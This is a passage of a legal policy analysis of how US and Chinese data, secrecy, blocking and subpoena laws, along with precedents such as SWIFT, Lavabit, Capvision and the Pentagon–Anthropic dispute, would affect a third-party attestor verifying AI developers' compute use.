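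Article 36 also has gaps. It applies only to data stored in China, so it stops protecting C's logs once A has moved them to Geneva. It covers foreign courts and law enforcement agencies, and the NSA is not obviously either, although anyone in China who gave the NSA the logs would risk an espionage charge. It also doesn't stop C from showing its logs to A. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, explains that China's ordinary limits on data exports apply to companies' internal investigations, and they probably apply to A's inspections too.

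US judges disagree about whether Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which restricts giving data to foreign judicial and law enforcement bodies, stops a company from giving documents to a private opponent in a lawsuit. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* lists decisions holding that the statute doesn't cover such handovers, even when a court orders them, and one that found the statute unclear. A company could more easily invoke Article 36 against a grand jury subpoena, since prosecutors are plainly part of law enforcement.

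A could ask China for approval, but Article 36 sets no deadline for a reply and, as Gibson Dunn (2021) points out, doesn't identify which authority grants approval. Asking could also expose the files. When investors suing the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi in New York requested documents, DiDi first submitted more than 40,000 documents to the Chinese authorities, according to Kaplan (2025) in *In re DiDi Global Inc. Securities Litigation*. After hearing back, it produced about 37,000 in full and 1,500 with redactions, and withheld about 2,100. If a US subpoena covered U's files on the Beijing server, A might have to show them to Chinese officials to get permission to hand them over.

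### State secrets and work secrets

The Law on Guarding State Secrets also applies to any data that contains state secrets. Officials classify information as a state secret because a leak could harm national security or interests, and this can include scientific and technological information. Commercial value alone doesn't make C's logs state secrets. But if C trains models for the military, some of its logs and test results could be classified, and C's consent to the inspection would not make it legal for A to see them.

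China revised this law in 2024 to require state bodies to protect "work secrets" as well, and Winston & Strawn's *Notes From The China Desk* describes the change as an expansion of protection. Work secrets are matters that a state body produces or obtains in its work that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. C's correspondence with a regulator might qualify, as might the results of a government test of its model, but C's own training code is unlikely to.

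Under these categories, C would have to remove secret material before A arrived, and A would have to accept C's word that a missing log was secret. A developer could therefore hide a forbidden training run by citing secrecy law, and A could not tell whether the claim was true. A should count chip-hours as unexplained if C withholds their logs on these grounds.

### The decrees of April 2026

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published Decrees 834 and 835, which strengthen its powers to resist foreign pressure on Chinese companies. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds that the decrees mostly organise and expand tools China has built since 2020.

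Decree 834 concerns supply chains, and its Article 13 restricts collecting information about them. Morgan Lewis treats the restriction as new and advises companies to consider pausing supply-chain audits. Debevoise, in *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), reads it as repeating bans on unlawful collection already in other laws. On that reading, an inspection that complies with the Data Security Law and the Counterespionage Law should also be safe under Decree 834. Debevoise still thinks the article probably covers supply-chain audits that the authorities have not approved.

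A's main question is what C's chips were doing, which isn't a question about supply chains. But A also has to rule out undeclared chips, and the obvious way is to trace C's purchases. Chinese officials might be particularly unhappy if A found that C had bought chips in breach of US export controls. Instead of tracing purchases, A could count the chips in C's data centres, but it would miss any that C keeps elsewhere.

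Article 15 lets officials investigate foreign organizations that harm, or threaten to harm, China's supply chains, and ban them from the country. If A honestly reported that C had broken the training limit and C's foreign suppliers then dropped it, officials could conceivably blame A for the harm. This would be a stretch, but Debevoise notes that the article is broadly worded and that it is unclear how officials will enforce it.

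Decree 835 deals with foreign states that claim power over conduct in China. The Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is unlawful by considering international law, how closely the conduct is connected to the foreign state, the harm to China's interests, and any other relevant factors. Once the ministry has identified a measure as unlawful, nobody may carry it out or help others carry it out. The ministry can also issue a prohibition order forbidding a particular organisation or person to comply.

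The first two uses of Decree 835 were both against requests for information, although Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) presents the decree alongside China's opposition to "unilateral sanctions and long-arm jurisdiction". CMS's *State Council Decree 835* describes announcements in May and August 2026 about EU investigations into whether subsidies had given an unfair advantage to two Chinese companies, the security scanner maker Nuctech and the online retailer JD.com. The August announcement objected to the EU demanding extensive information about operations in China, without specifying which demands it meant. It did not dispute the EU's power to review JD.com's case.

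Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026) conclude in *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction* that other foreign regulators could provoke the same response if they demand documents in China without a genuine connection to the case. A US subpoena for C's logs in Beijing would look like such a demand. Prosecutors could answer that smuggled American chips give the US a genuine connection, but the Chinese ministry would decide whether that was enough.

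The decree allows exemptions in special circumstances. Debevoise reads it as offering them only to Chinese citizens and organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. In Beijing, as in Washington, A would therefore be better off with a separately incorporated subsidiary than with a branch. But the ministry can inspect premises and collect documents while it decides whether a foreign measure is unlawful, so a subpoena from Washington could give Chinese officials a new reason to examine A's files in Beijing.

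### The Malicious Entity List and the first blocking order

Decree 835 also creates a Malicious Entity List for foreign organisations and people who promote or help carry out a measure that China has identified as unlawful. Officials can freeze a listed organisation's assets in China, deny its staff visas and forbid anyone in China to give it data. A ban on giving A data would end its work, because C could no longer legally show it anything.

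A could face these penalties without being on the list. According to Reed Smith, officials can extend them to any organisation that a listed body controls or helped to set up or run. Suppose U and C found A together, and U later lobbies for tighter US chip controls. Morgan Lewis warns that "promote" might cover lobbying. If China identified the controls as unlawful and listed U, it could apply the same penalties to A. The developers should therefore fund A through someone else and keep their own executives off its board.

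CMS reported after the August announcement that China had not publicly listed anyone or issued a prohibition order under Decree 835. China has used its older lists more. Morgan Lewis counts 67 additions to China's Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024.

China's Ministry of Commerce issued the country's first blocking order on 2 May 2026, under 2021 rules rather than Decree 835. The order barred Chinese citizens and organisations from recognising, enforcing or complying with US sanctions on five Chinese companies that the US accused of taking part in Iranian oil deals. A blocking order names a foreign law or measure and is directed at the public, whereas a prohibition order is directed at particular people.

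The May order does not affect A's files, but a similar one could affect A if the US sanctioned C. US law might then require A to stop working for C, while Chinese law forbade it to comply with the sanctions. C could also sue A in a Chinese court. Morgan Lewis reports that one claim under China's anti-sanctions law settled for 99.7 million yuan (about $14.7 million).

Decree 837 is less prominent but may matter more in daily work. *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) reports that it restricts transfers of technology, data and technical staff out of China. C might therefore need permission to send code samples to Geneva or lend A an engineer.

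| Chinese rule | What it restricts | Could it affect A? |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving foreign courts or police data stored in China | Yes, if A keeps files in China |
| State Secrets Law | Disclosing classified material and work secrets | Yes, if C's records contain any |
| Decree 834 | Collecting information about supply chains, or harming them | Possibly, if A traces C's chips |
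| Decree 835 | Carrying out foreign measures that China has identified as unlawful | Possibly, if one covers a demand to A |
| Decree 837 | Sending technology, data and technical staff abroad | Probably, if A takes C's files out of China |
| Blocking rules of 2021 | Complying with foreign laws named in an order | Only if sanctions affect A's work for C |

On 30 November 2026 three US government bodies warned American companies about six recent Chinese decrees, including these three. The notice, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026), described "elevated risks to U.S. company executives and employees". China's commerce ministry rejected the assessment the next day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026). Roberts and colleagues, by contrast, think Decrees 834 and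 835 change little for businesses already used to China's countermeasures. That may be true of a manufacturer, but an attestor has more to worry about because its whole business is collecting information, the only activity against which China has so far used Decree 835.

### How a US judge weighs a Chinese prohibition

US judges treat a foreign prohibition as one consideration among several. The Supreme Court set out the approach in 1987, in a case involving the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that judges must look at the facts and the sovereign interests in each case before deciding whether to use an international treaty on gathering evidence. They now usually ask:

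- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether the other side could get it another way;
- which country's interests would suffer more.

Four justices partly dissented because they doubted that American judges would weigh foreign interests fairly. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* argues that all their warnings came true.

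A party that relies on foreign law to resist disclosure must first prove that the law forbids it. In *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Syntronic AB* (2022), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took that rule from a 1989 grand jury case, so it would apply to A too. Cadence, a US software company, had accused Syntronic of using its programs without a licence. The judge ordered Syntronic to send 24 computers from China to the US for inspection. Syntronic replied that the computers might contain employees' personal information, and that China's Personal Information Protection Law required the employees' consent to send it abroad. Some employees had refused, and Syntronic could not find others.

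The judge noted that the Chinese law does not require consent where someone must handle the data to meet a legal obligation. Syntronic's expert thought this obviously meant an obligation under Chinese law. The judge found nothing in the text to support that, and decided that his own order counted as a legal obligation. He relied partly on a commentary by experts who had helped draft the law. The district judge upheld his orders that September.

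C should be cautious about relying on this case, because Syntronic raised its objection late and did not pursue an argument that it needed approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 36 requires that approval and contains no exception for legal obligations. A would therefore have a much better chance than Syntronic of proving that Chinese law forbade disclosure.

But a US judge can still order disclosure. In a later New York case, the court held that the defendants would have to produce the information even if Chinese law prohibited it, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Another Court Rejects Chinese Data Privacy Law as a Bar*.

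DiDi did better. Kaplan accepted that Chinese law prohibited DiDi from disclosing the documents it had withheld, because the Chinese authorities had reviewed them and objected. He treated the objection as evidence of a legitimate Chinese interest. The investors had not shown that the redacted passages mattered much, and other defendants had already produced most of those documents in full. Kaplan declined to order everything produced "at least yet". DiDi had labelled almost all of the withheld documents "government information", and he told it to describe them properly so that the investors could ask for specific ones.

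About six weeks earlier, Kaplan had ordered a DiDi witness to testify despite similar objections, and the witness answered nearly all the factual questions. DiDi warned of severe criminal liability in China, but by its own account it had suffered none for largely complying with that order. This makes it harder for other companies to claim that obeying a US court would expose them to severe liability in China.

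A would probably lose if the grand jury asked for C's chip logs. The logs could prove the smuggling, the request would be narrow, and the grand jury might have no power over C itself. In A's favour, the logs come from China and the Chinese government would object. A would have a better chance of protecting its correspondence with C's staff if the messages had little to do with chips.

A should still ask China for permission and keep a record of the answer. Kaplan explains that the Supreme Court has considered a party's good faith and hardship when deciding how to punish it for disobeying an order. An attestor that sought permission in good faith and failed to get it might receive a lighter penalty than one that refused to comply without asking.

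### US rules that could keep U's files from A

The US has no general equivalent of Article 36, but its export controls can have a similar effect. Letting a foreign national read controlled technology or source code can count as exporting it to that person's country, even in an office in California. If exporting U's training code to China required a licence, U might need one before one of A's Chinese engineers could read the code. Much ordinary AI code isn't controlled this way, but technical details of advanced chips often are, and code written for a custom chip might reveal some of them.

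Export rules might therefore force A to restrict access to some files by employees' nationality, even if it would rather treat all employees alike. It could ask U to identify the controlled files beforehand and apply for licences, which would at least confine the restriction to those files.

Winston & Strawn notes that the US also limits transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive personal data to China, under an order President Biden issued in 2024. The resulting rules cover large collections of health, financial and location records, among others. They restrict transfers to people who live in China or work for Chinese companies, and to organisations that are at least half Chinese-owned. That would include the staff of A's Beijing office, but not normally a Chinese engineer who lives in Geneva and works for a Swiss foundation.

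This could interfere with the check in which A re-runs random segments of U's training, because the training data might contain such records. U could exclude the segments that contain them from the draw, but then U would know which parts of its training A could never check, and those would be the obvious place to hide something.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced US chips and servers. If A re-ran C's training on rented American chips, C's engineers might now need permission to log in and help. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rules on both sides could therefore change again before an inspection began.

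A's Beijing office could cite US export controls if Chinese state security demanded U's code, but this would probably not help much. The duty to cooperate under Article 35 of the Data Security Law has no exception for foreign prohibitions, and it does not require officials to weigh US interests as an American judge would weigh Chinese ones. China could also identify the export rule as unlawful under Decree 835, and A would then break Chinese law by following the rule.

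### The fight over audit papers

Accountants have spent more than a decade in a similar conflict. A Chinese company that sells shares in the US needs an auditor to check its accounts, and a US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditor. For these inspections, the PCAOB needs the auditor's working papers, which contain the evidence behind the auditor's conclusion. The auditor is in much the same position as A, since it sees a company's private records and publishes only a conclusion.

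Chinese audit firms refused to give US regulators their audit papers, arguing that Chinese secrecy law forbade it. In January 2014 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, ordered six-month suspensions for the Chinese affiliates of the four biggest accounting networks. He had little sympathy for the firms because they had taken on US-listed clients knowing that the two countries' laws might conflict. The suspensions never took effect, and the firms settled in February 2015, paying $500,000 each.

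Congress then threatened the auditors' clients. Under a 2020 law, the SEC would ban trading in a company's shares if Chinese authorities obstructed inspections of its auditor for three years in a row. The PCAOB made its first finding of obstruction in 2021. In August 2022 it signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three main terms:

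- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors can view complete working papers with nothing removed, and keep information as needed.
- Inspectors can directly interview everyone who worked on an audit.

The Chinese securities regulator described the deal differently, saying that the Americans would obtain papers through the Chinese authorities, who would also take part in interviews. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they would give an employee very different ideas of who would hear what they said in an interview.

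Inspectors spent about seven weeks at the Hong Kong offices of PwC and KPMG that autumn. Yiu reports in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records* that China had never before allowed audit records to leave the mainland for inspection. The PCAOB concluded in December that the Chinese authorities had not obstructed it, and about 170 companies no longer faced an immediate risk of delisting. The inspectors had enough access to find serious faults in seven of the first eight audits they reported on.

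It is less clear how much access the PCAOB has in 2026. Its chair in 2022, Erica Williams, called the first inspections a beginning and promised to consider a new finding of obstruction if China interfered. The board had made no such finding by the end of 2024, which suggests the arrangement outlasted its first year. China could still end it by refusing the next request.

### What an attestor could borrow

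The audit dispute is a poor model for protecting confidentiality, because it ended with a foreign state reading the auditors' files. China kept its prohibition for years, then allowed the inspections when refusing threatened the US listings of about 170 companies. C should expect China to treat Article 36 the same way. If the US threatened something China valued more than the secrecy of C's logs, Chinese officials could approve the logs' release, and A would lose its legal reason to refuse.

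The protocol is more useful as a guide to running an inspection. Before any inspector arrived, the two governments agreed on who would choose the files, who could see them and where, so no audit firm had to decide which country's law to break. U and C could ask both governments for a similar agreement. A would choose which records to inspect, since a developer that chose them could steer A away from a forbidden run.

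A should keep less than the PCAOB does. Regulators keep evidence so that they can punish people later. A needs to see complete records, but it could take away only its finding and whatever it needs to defend that finding. If A's staff read C's logs on C's premises and left without a copy, a US subpoena could still make them testify, but it could not get the logs from them.

The terms for interviews need the most care. If Chinese officials attended A's interviews with C's employees, or American officials attended those with U's, no employee would report false logs. A should ask both governments to agree in writing that no official will attend. It should also be wary of copying the choice of Hong Kong. Hong Kong suited an inspection of Chinese records, but it is Chinese territory and has had its own national security law since 2024. A could reasonably read C's files there, but it should not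 bring U's.

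## Have these states used such powers on intermediaries that had promised confidentiality?

The US has forced at least two companies, the Belgian payments network SWIFT and the American email service Lavabit, to hand over material that their customers trusted them to protect. In the known Chinese cases, China instead punished companies for gathering information for foreign clients. There appears to be no documented case of China using Article 7 or 14 of the National Intelligence Law against a company, but secrecy rules would hide most such cases.

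### SWIFT's second copy

SWIFT carries payment messages between banks. In 2006 about 7,800 financial institutions used it, and it handled more than 11 million messages a day. It promised to keep them confidential. However, its policy warned clients that it might have to disclose messages if it received a subpoena or another lawful order, as SWIFT (2006) pointed out in its reply to Belgium's privacy regulator.

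SWIFT stored every message for 124 days in two centres, one in Europe and one in the US, so that payments could continue if one centre failed. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on SWIFT's US branch for messages stored there. These were administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without asking a judge. The Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) describes the subpoenas as mass requests that did not name individuals. The messages went into a "black box", which the Treasury then searched for links to terrorism.

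SWIFT told the central banks that oversee it about the US Treasury's subpoenas, but not its clients. Belgium's central bank decided that the matter was outside its responsibilities. SWIFT later argued that its clients already knew from its policy that subpoenas were possible. That was true, but clients could not tell from the policy whether the Treasury had taken no messages or millions.

SWIFT complied because it believed US law left it no choice, but it negotiated some limits. The Treasury could open only data relevant to a terrorism investigation, SWIFT could monitor the searches as they happened, and an outside company audited them. SWIFT thought a lawsuit would almost certainly fail and leave the Treasury with the data and none of these limits. A might face the same choice with less bargaining power, because the Treasury wanted a steady supply of messages for years, whereas a prosecutor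 might need C's logs only once.

Press reports exposed the subpoenas in June 2006, nearly five years after the attacks, according to *SWIFT en het American Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, a summary on a Dutch parliamentary information site. That September, the Belgian regulator found that SWIFT had made substantial errors of judgement and should have told European authorities from the start. Belgium's prime minister said his government would not go to court to stop the transfers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*. After a longer review, the regulator concluded in December 2008 that SWIFT had been obliged to obey the subpoenas and had complied with Belgian law, according to Swift (2008).

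In early 2010 SWIFT began storing messages between European banks only in Europe, where subpoenas to its US centre could not reach them. The move fully protected those messages for only a few months. SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains that an EU-US agreement, in force since 1 August 2010, subjected the company to binding requests for data in its European centre too. The agreement excluded payments under SEPA, Europe's common scheme for euro transfers, and SWIFT did not archive the files that carried them, so it had none to retrieve.

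An attestor could end up in SWIFT's position without opening a US office if its cloud company kept backup copies of C's logs in Virginia.

### Lavabit's keys

Lavabit attracted customers by offering stronger encryption than most email services. According to the appeals court's opinion, *In re* (Agee, 2014), Lavabit encrypted stored emails so that in theory only the account's owner could read them. The protection was weaker in practice. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, led FBI agents to believe that he could decrypt one customer's information but would not.

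The FBI was investigating that customer, and on 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge authorised it to record whom the customer wrote to and when, but not the contents of the emails. Levison told the agents the same day that he did not intend to comply. On 16 July the government obtained a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for the keys that Lavabit used to encrypt its traffic. Lavabit had only five pairs of keys for more than 400,000 users, so handing over the keys needed to monitor one user would expose the others. The trial judge thought it reasonable to rely on the government not to collect anyone else's data.

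Levison could not warn his users because the case was under seal. He asked the judge to unseal it, and the judge refused on 1 August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*.

In July, Levison had offered a compromise: he would collect the customer's records himself for $2,000 and pass them on, possibly only after 60 days. The government refused because it wanted the records immediately and could not check the accuracy of any he collected. When the judge ordered him to surrender the keys, he gave the FBI an 11-page printout in tiny, largely illegible type. The judge then fined him and Lavabit $5,000 a day. Two days later, on 7 August, he handed over usable keys and shut the company down.

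The public learned that something was wrong when Levison shut the service down. He said he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people", but did not explain further. By 24 October the dispute over the keys was public, and civil liberties groups filed a brief supporting him, as the ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key* recounts. The appeals court upheld the penalties in April 2014 because Levison had not raised his main legal arguments in time. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* notes that the ruling left open whether the government can demand such keys at all.

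Levison gave in after two days of fines at $5,000 a day, much sooner than the earlier arithmetic about A would suggest. At that rate, fines would take 200 days to reach the $1 million that A expected to lose by secretly obeying. But Levison and his company were already in contempt of court, and an earlier order had warned of criminal contempt, which can mean prison. An attestor's director might not hold out much longer than Levison did.

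The arithmetic does not account for Levison's decision to close his business rather than keep making a promise he could no longer honour. If A did the same, U and C would at least get a warning, but A could not recover any files it had already handed over.

The case also makes A's signing key look less safe. The appeals court noted that anyone with Lavabit's private keys could impersonate its servers. The government apparently wanted the keys only to read traffic, but it could have used them for impersonation too. If A used the same key to sign findings and to protect its messages, a government that obtained the key to read the messages could also forge findings, so A should use separate keys.

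### Mintz and Capvision

Chinese authorities accused Mintz of collecting information without permission and Capvision of helping secrets leave the country. These cases are much better evidence of how dangerous it could be to inspect C than of whether China would make A hand over U's files.

Mintz, a US due-diligence firm, investigates companies and people for clients who may do business with them. Such firms normally promise their clients discretion. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided Mintz's Beijing office, closed it and detained five local employees. There is no public sign that the authorities had first asked for clients' files.

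Mintz could speak about the raid, at least at first. It told CNN (2023) that it had received no official legal notice of a case against it and had asked the authorities to release its staff. Within days, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the company was suspected of illegal business operations.

In a notice posted on its website in July, Beijing's statistics bureau found that Mintz had carried out 37 "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval between March 2019 and July 2022. The bureau confiscated 5.34 million yuan of proceeds and added a penalty of about the same size, for a total of about $1.5 million, Insurance Journal reported. The Associated Press' *China fines US research firm $1.5 million in crackdown on information-gathering* (2023) adds that the notice gave no details of the violation. By March 2025 China had released the employees, and Mintz had closed its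 Beijing and Hong Kong operations, according to Michigan Public.

Chinese authorities treated Mintz's due diligence as a statistical investigation, which makes it harder to assume that A could check chip logs without a licence. Adding up C's chip-hours for a US competitor is closer to a statistical investigation than most due diligence is.

Capvision, a Shanghai consultancy, sold clients phone conversations with Chinese experts. It made promises to both groups, kept clients' identities from the experts, and used contracts that made the experts responsible for keeping secrets. In its 2022 share prospectus, Capvision also said it did not know what was discussed on the calls, according to the South China Morning Post.

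State security officers, market regulators and statistics officials raided the offices of Capvision, a consulting firm, in several cities at the same time in spring 2023. The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision*, which translates two Chinese television reports, describes officers in Suzhou questioning staff and inspecting items. The reports named the Counterespionage Law as one basis for further action.

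The state chose to publicise this case, and national television devoted a prime-time programme to it on 8 May. According to the programme, Capvision had taken more than 2,000 payments worth over $70 million from overseas companies between 2017 and 2020, and some of those companies had close ties to foreign governments, militaries and intelligence agencies. *Capvision accused of abetting foreign spy services* (Jiang, 2023), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported the programme's claims that Capvision had encouraged experts to disclose confidential information and hidden its clients' identities from them. RTHK (2023), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that a foreign ministry spokesman had said the action would protect national security and help the industry develop healthily.

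Capvision did not contest the allegations in public. It posted that "national interests come first" soon after the programme, and its Hong Kong office declined to comment the next day. The television reports said only that state security had dealt with the companies involved according to law, and did not mention a fine.

The harshest punishment the reports described was a six-year prison sentence for one of the experts, Han, a senior researcher at a state-owned company. A court convicted him of stealing state secrets and intelligence and providing them to foreigners. According to the programme, he at first refused to discuss a product's costs and profits, but Capvision then phoned to offer him double the fee. He went on to do more than 100 consultations, most for overseas clients, and downloaded nearly 5,000 files from his employer's network.

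The account comes entirely from the state, and Han's conduct was much worse than telling an inspector that some logs are false. But the case supports the earlier worry that C's employees would face greater risks than A would. It also shows that an intermediary cannot rely on claiming ignorance of the information that passes through it. If the programme was accurate, Capvision's staff knew enough about at least one call to pay an expert to answer a question he had refused to answer.

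A raid over leaks can also give the state the intermediary's files. Someone must have examined financial records to count Capvision's payments from abroad, although investigators may have got those records from banks rather than from Capvision. If officers raided A's Beijing office because they suspected it of leaking C's secrets, they could also copy U's files. U would see news of a spying case but could not tell whether its code had been taken.

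An older case may resemble A's work more closely. Michigan Public reports that in 2021 Chinese police raided a foreign auditing firm working on investigations related to Xinjiang, the western region where the United Nations says China may have committed crimes against humanity. Like A, the firm's auditors would be looking for facts that the authorities might not want a foreign client to have.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

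In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence.

In this case Anthropic had promised to limit how its models were used, not to keep anyone's information confidential. It would not let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until that Friday to drop these limits. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened either to declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would stop military contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, or to invoke the Act. A senior defence official told Axios that the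 Act would force Anthropic to adapt its model without any safeguards.

Both sides' accounts support the report. Anthropic's chief executive confirmed the threat two days later and refused to comply, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). No secrecy order stopped him from speaking. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

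The Pentagon carried out the other threat on 4 March, when it notified Anthropic that the company was a supply chain risk, according to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge in one of its two cases ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In the other case, a Washington appeals court upheld a designation made under a different rule. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). It was still seeking one in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree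 to rehear the case.

So no court has tested whether the Act could force a company to change an AI model. A defence consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue that the Act is for speeding up production of ordinary commercial products, whereas the military wanted custom software.

In January 2024 the Biden administration used the Act to make AI developers report the results of safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the underlying order a year later, but another president could issue a similar one. Such an order would probably cover U's dangerous-capability tests, and U would have to report them whether or not A existed.

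In June 2026 the US government went beyond threats and imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). In October a senior Pentagon official promised to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

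These actions in 2026, though not demands for secrets, show that US officials will compel a leading AI company when they want something badly enough, and that they may punish a refusal under a different law from the one they first mentioned. Clarke made a similar point about officials in China, but Anthropic was able to refuse openly, sue and win in at least one court. A small attestor might have the same rights but not the money to use them, and a demand with a nondisclosure order would deprive it of public support.

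### The missing Chinese cases

Critics of the National Intelligence Law generally argue from its wording. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, lists foreign governments' reactions to Chinese espionage and the law. Australia and Sweden kept Huawei out of their 5G networks, India banned TikTok, and Switzerland closed a Chinese-owned hotel next to an airbase. These governments were responding to what China might demand, and the article does not identify an actual demand. It notes that Huawei and TikTok have both argued that China never made one.

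A thorough search of Chinese-language records might turn up a case in which China used Article 7 or 14 to take a company's files. Until someone finds one, it would be wrong to tell U that China has done this, or that the lack of known cases makes a Beijing attestor safe.

The lack of known cases should reassure U less if demands are unlikely to become public. Suppose U thinks it equally likely that Chinese agencies have made 20 such demands or none. If each demand has a 2% chance of becoming public, there is a 67% chance that all 20 would stay hidden (0.98²⁰), so finding no cases should lower U's estimate of the probability that the demands were made only from 50% to 40%. If each demand had a 20% chance of becoming public, finding no cases should lower that estimate to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but 2% seems closer to the truth than 20%, because a recipient can be detained for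 revealing a demand and gains little from doing so.

Chinese court records would not help much in answering this question. *Rule by Law*, published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, notes that Chinese courts have published tens of millions of decisions since 2014 but appear to have left out many sensitive ones. Officials also act on Communist Party directives that are never published. The commission often criticizes China, but its claim about omitted decisions rests on scholars' analysis of the court records.

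US cases are easier to find because companies can fight orders in court, judges publish at least some of their opinions, and journalists can report leaks. The Lavabit case is known in detail because Levison resisted and then appealed, and the public learned of the surveillance directives to Yahoo because Yahoo challenged them. Companies that comply quietly rarely leave such a record, and SWIFT's cooperation might still be secret if nobody had leaked it to the press.

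Two known US cases and no known Chinese ones therefore do not show that the US makes more of these demands. The Chinese record is also skewed towards cases that the authorities chose to publicise. They had good reason to publicise the Capvision case, since doing so warned other experts not to talk to foreigners. Publicising a demand for a company's files would offer no such benefit and would discourage foreign companies from keeping anything in China.

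An attestor's own record is hard to interpret in either country because demands can take years to become known. SWIFT's clients did not learn about the subpoenas for almost five years. If A opened in 2027 and nobody had heard of a demand by 2030, C could not conclude that the US had made none, and U would have even less reason to conclude that about China.

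## How have courts and regulators judged promises made under these laws?

Courts and regulators outside the US and China have had to decide whether a company could keep its promises if a state used its legal powers against it, usually without knowing of any secret demand that had tested those promises. U and C would be in the same position when judging an attestor. The EU's rulings are especially useful because the EU belongs to neither side and has judged both countries' laws by the same test, which lets a company send personal data abroad only if the protection there is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

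A's correspondence with staff is the main personal data it holds. If A were an Irish foundation, EU law would restrict it from sending notes of interviews with C's employees to a Beijing office. The rulings only show how a careful outsider might reason about logs and code.

### What the EU's top court found wrong with US law

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to Ireland's data regulator that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the US, where intelligence agencies could get it. Companies could justify such transfers under Privacy Shield, a 2016 decision in which the European Commission had approved US protections, or through standard contract clauses in which the sender and recipient promised EU-level protection.

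The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), struck down Privacy Shield but upheld the standard contractual clauses. In a passage reproduced by Privacy SOS, a US civil liberties site, the judges found that Section 702 set no limits on the surveillance programmes it allowed and gave no guarantees to the foreigners they might target. The US surveillance court did not make up for this, because it approved yearly programmes rather than individual targets.

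The judges also thought that foreigners had no real way to complain. A presidential directive gave them some protection, but they could not enforce it in court. The US had instead offered an ombudsperson in the State Department, but there was no evidence that this official could give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

Contract clauses could not fix these defects because they bind only the companies that sign them. The Irish regulator provisionally reached the same view in 2016, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*, a judgment on Swedish surveillance. The CJEU still upheld the clauses because they require the sender to verify that the recipient can keep its promises under local law, and to add other safeguards if necessary, as the European Parliament's *The CJEU judgment in the Schrems II case* explains. If those safeguards are not enough,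 the sender must stop the transfer. The recipient must also warn the sender if it can no longer comply.

A's contract with C could work the same way. It couldn't prevent the US from taking logs A already had, but it could limit the loss by requiring A to warn C, so that C could stop sending logs. A could give that warning about a new statute, but not about a secret directive.

The court looked at what US law allowed, so Schrems did not have to show that any agency had read his data. C would have to judge an attestor the same way.

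### The replacement for Privacy Shield

The US responded in 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which also bans spying to give US companies a competitive advantage. eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* describes the new Data Protection Review Court, which handles EU citizens' complaints about US surveillance. The European Commission approved US protections again in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, then asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the approval.

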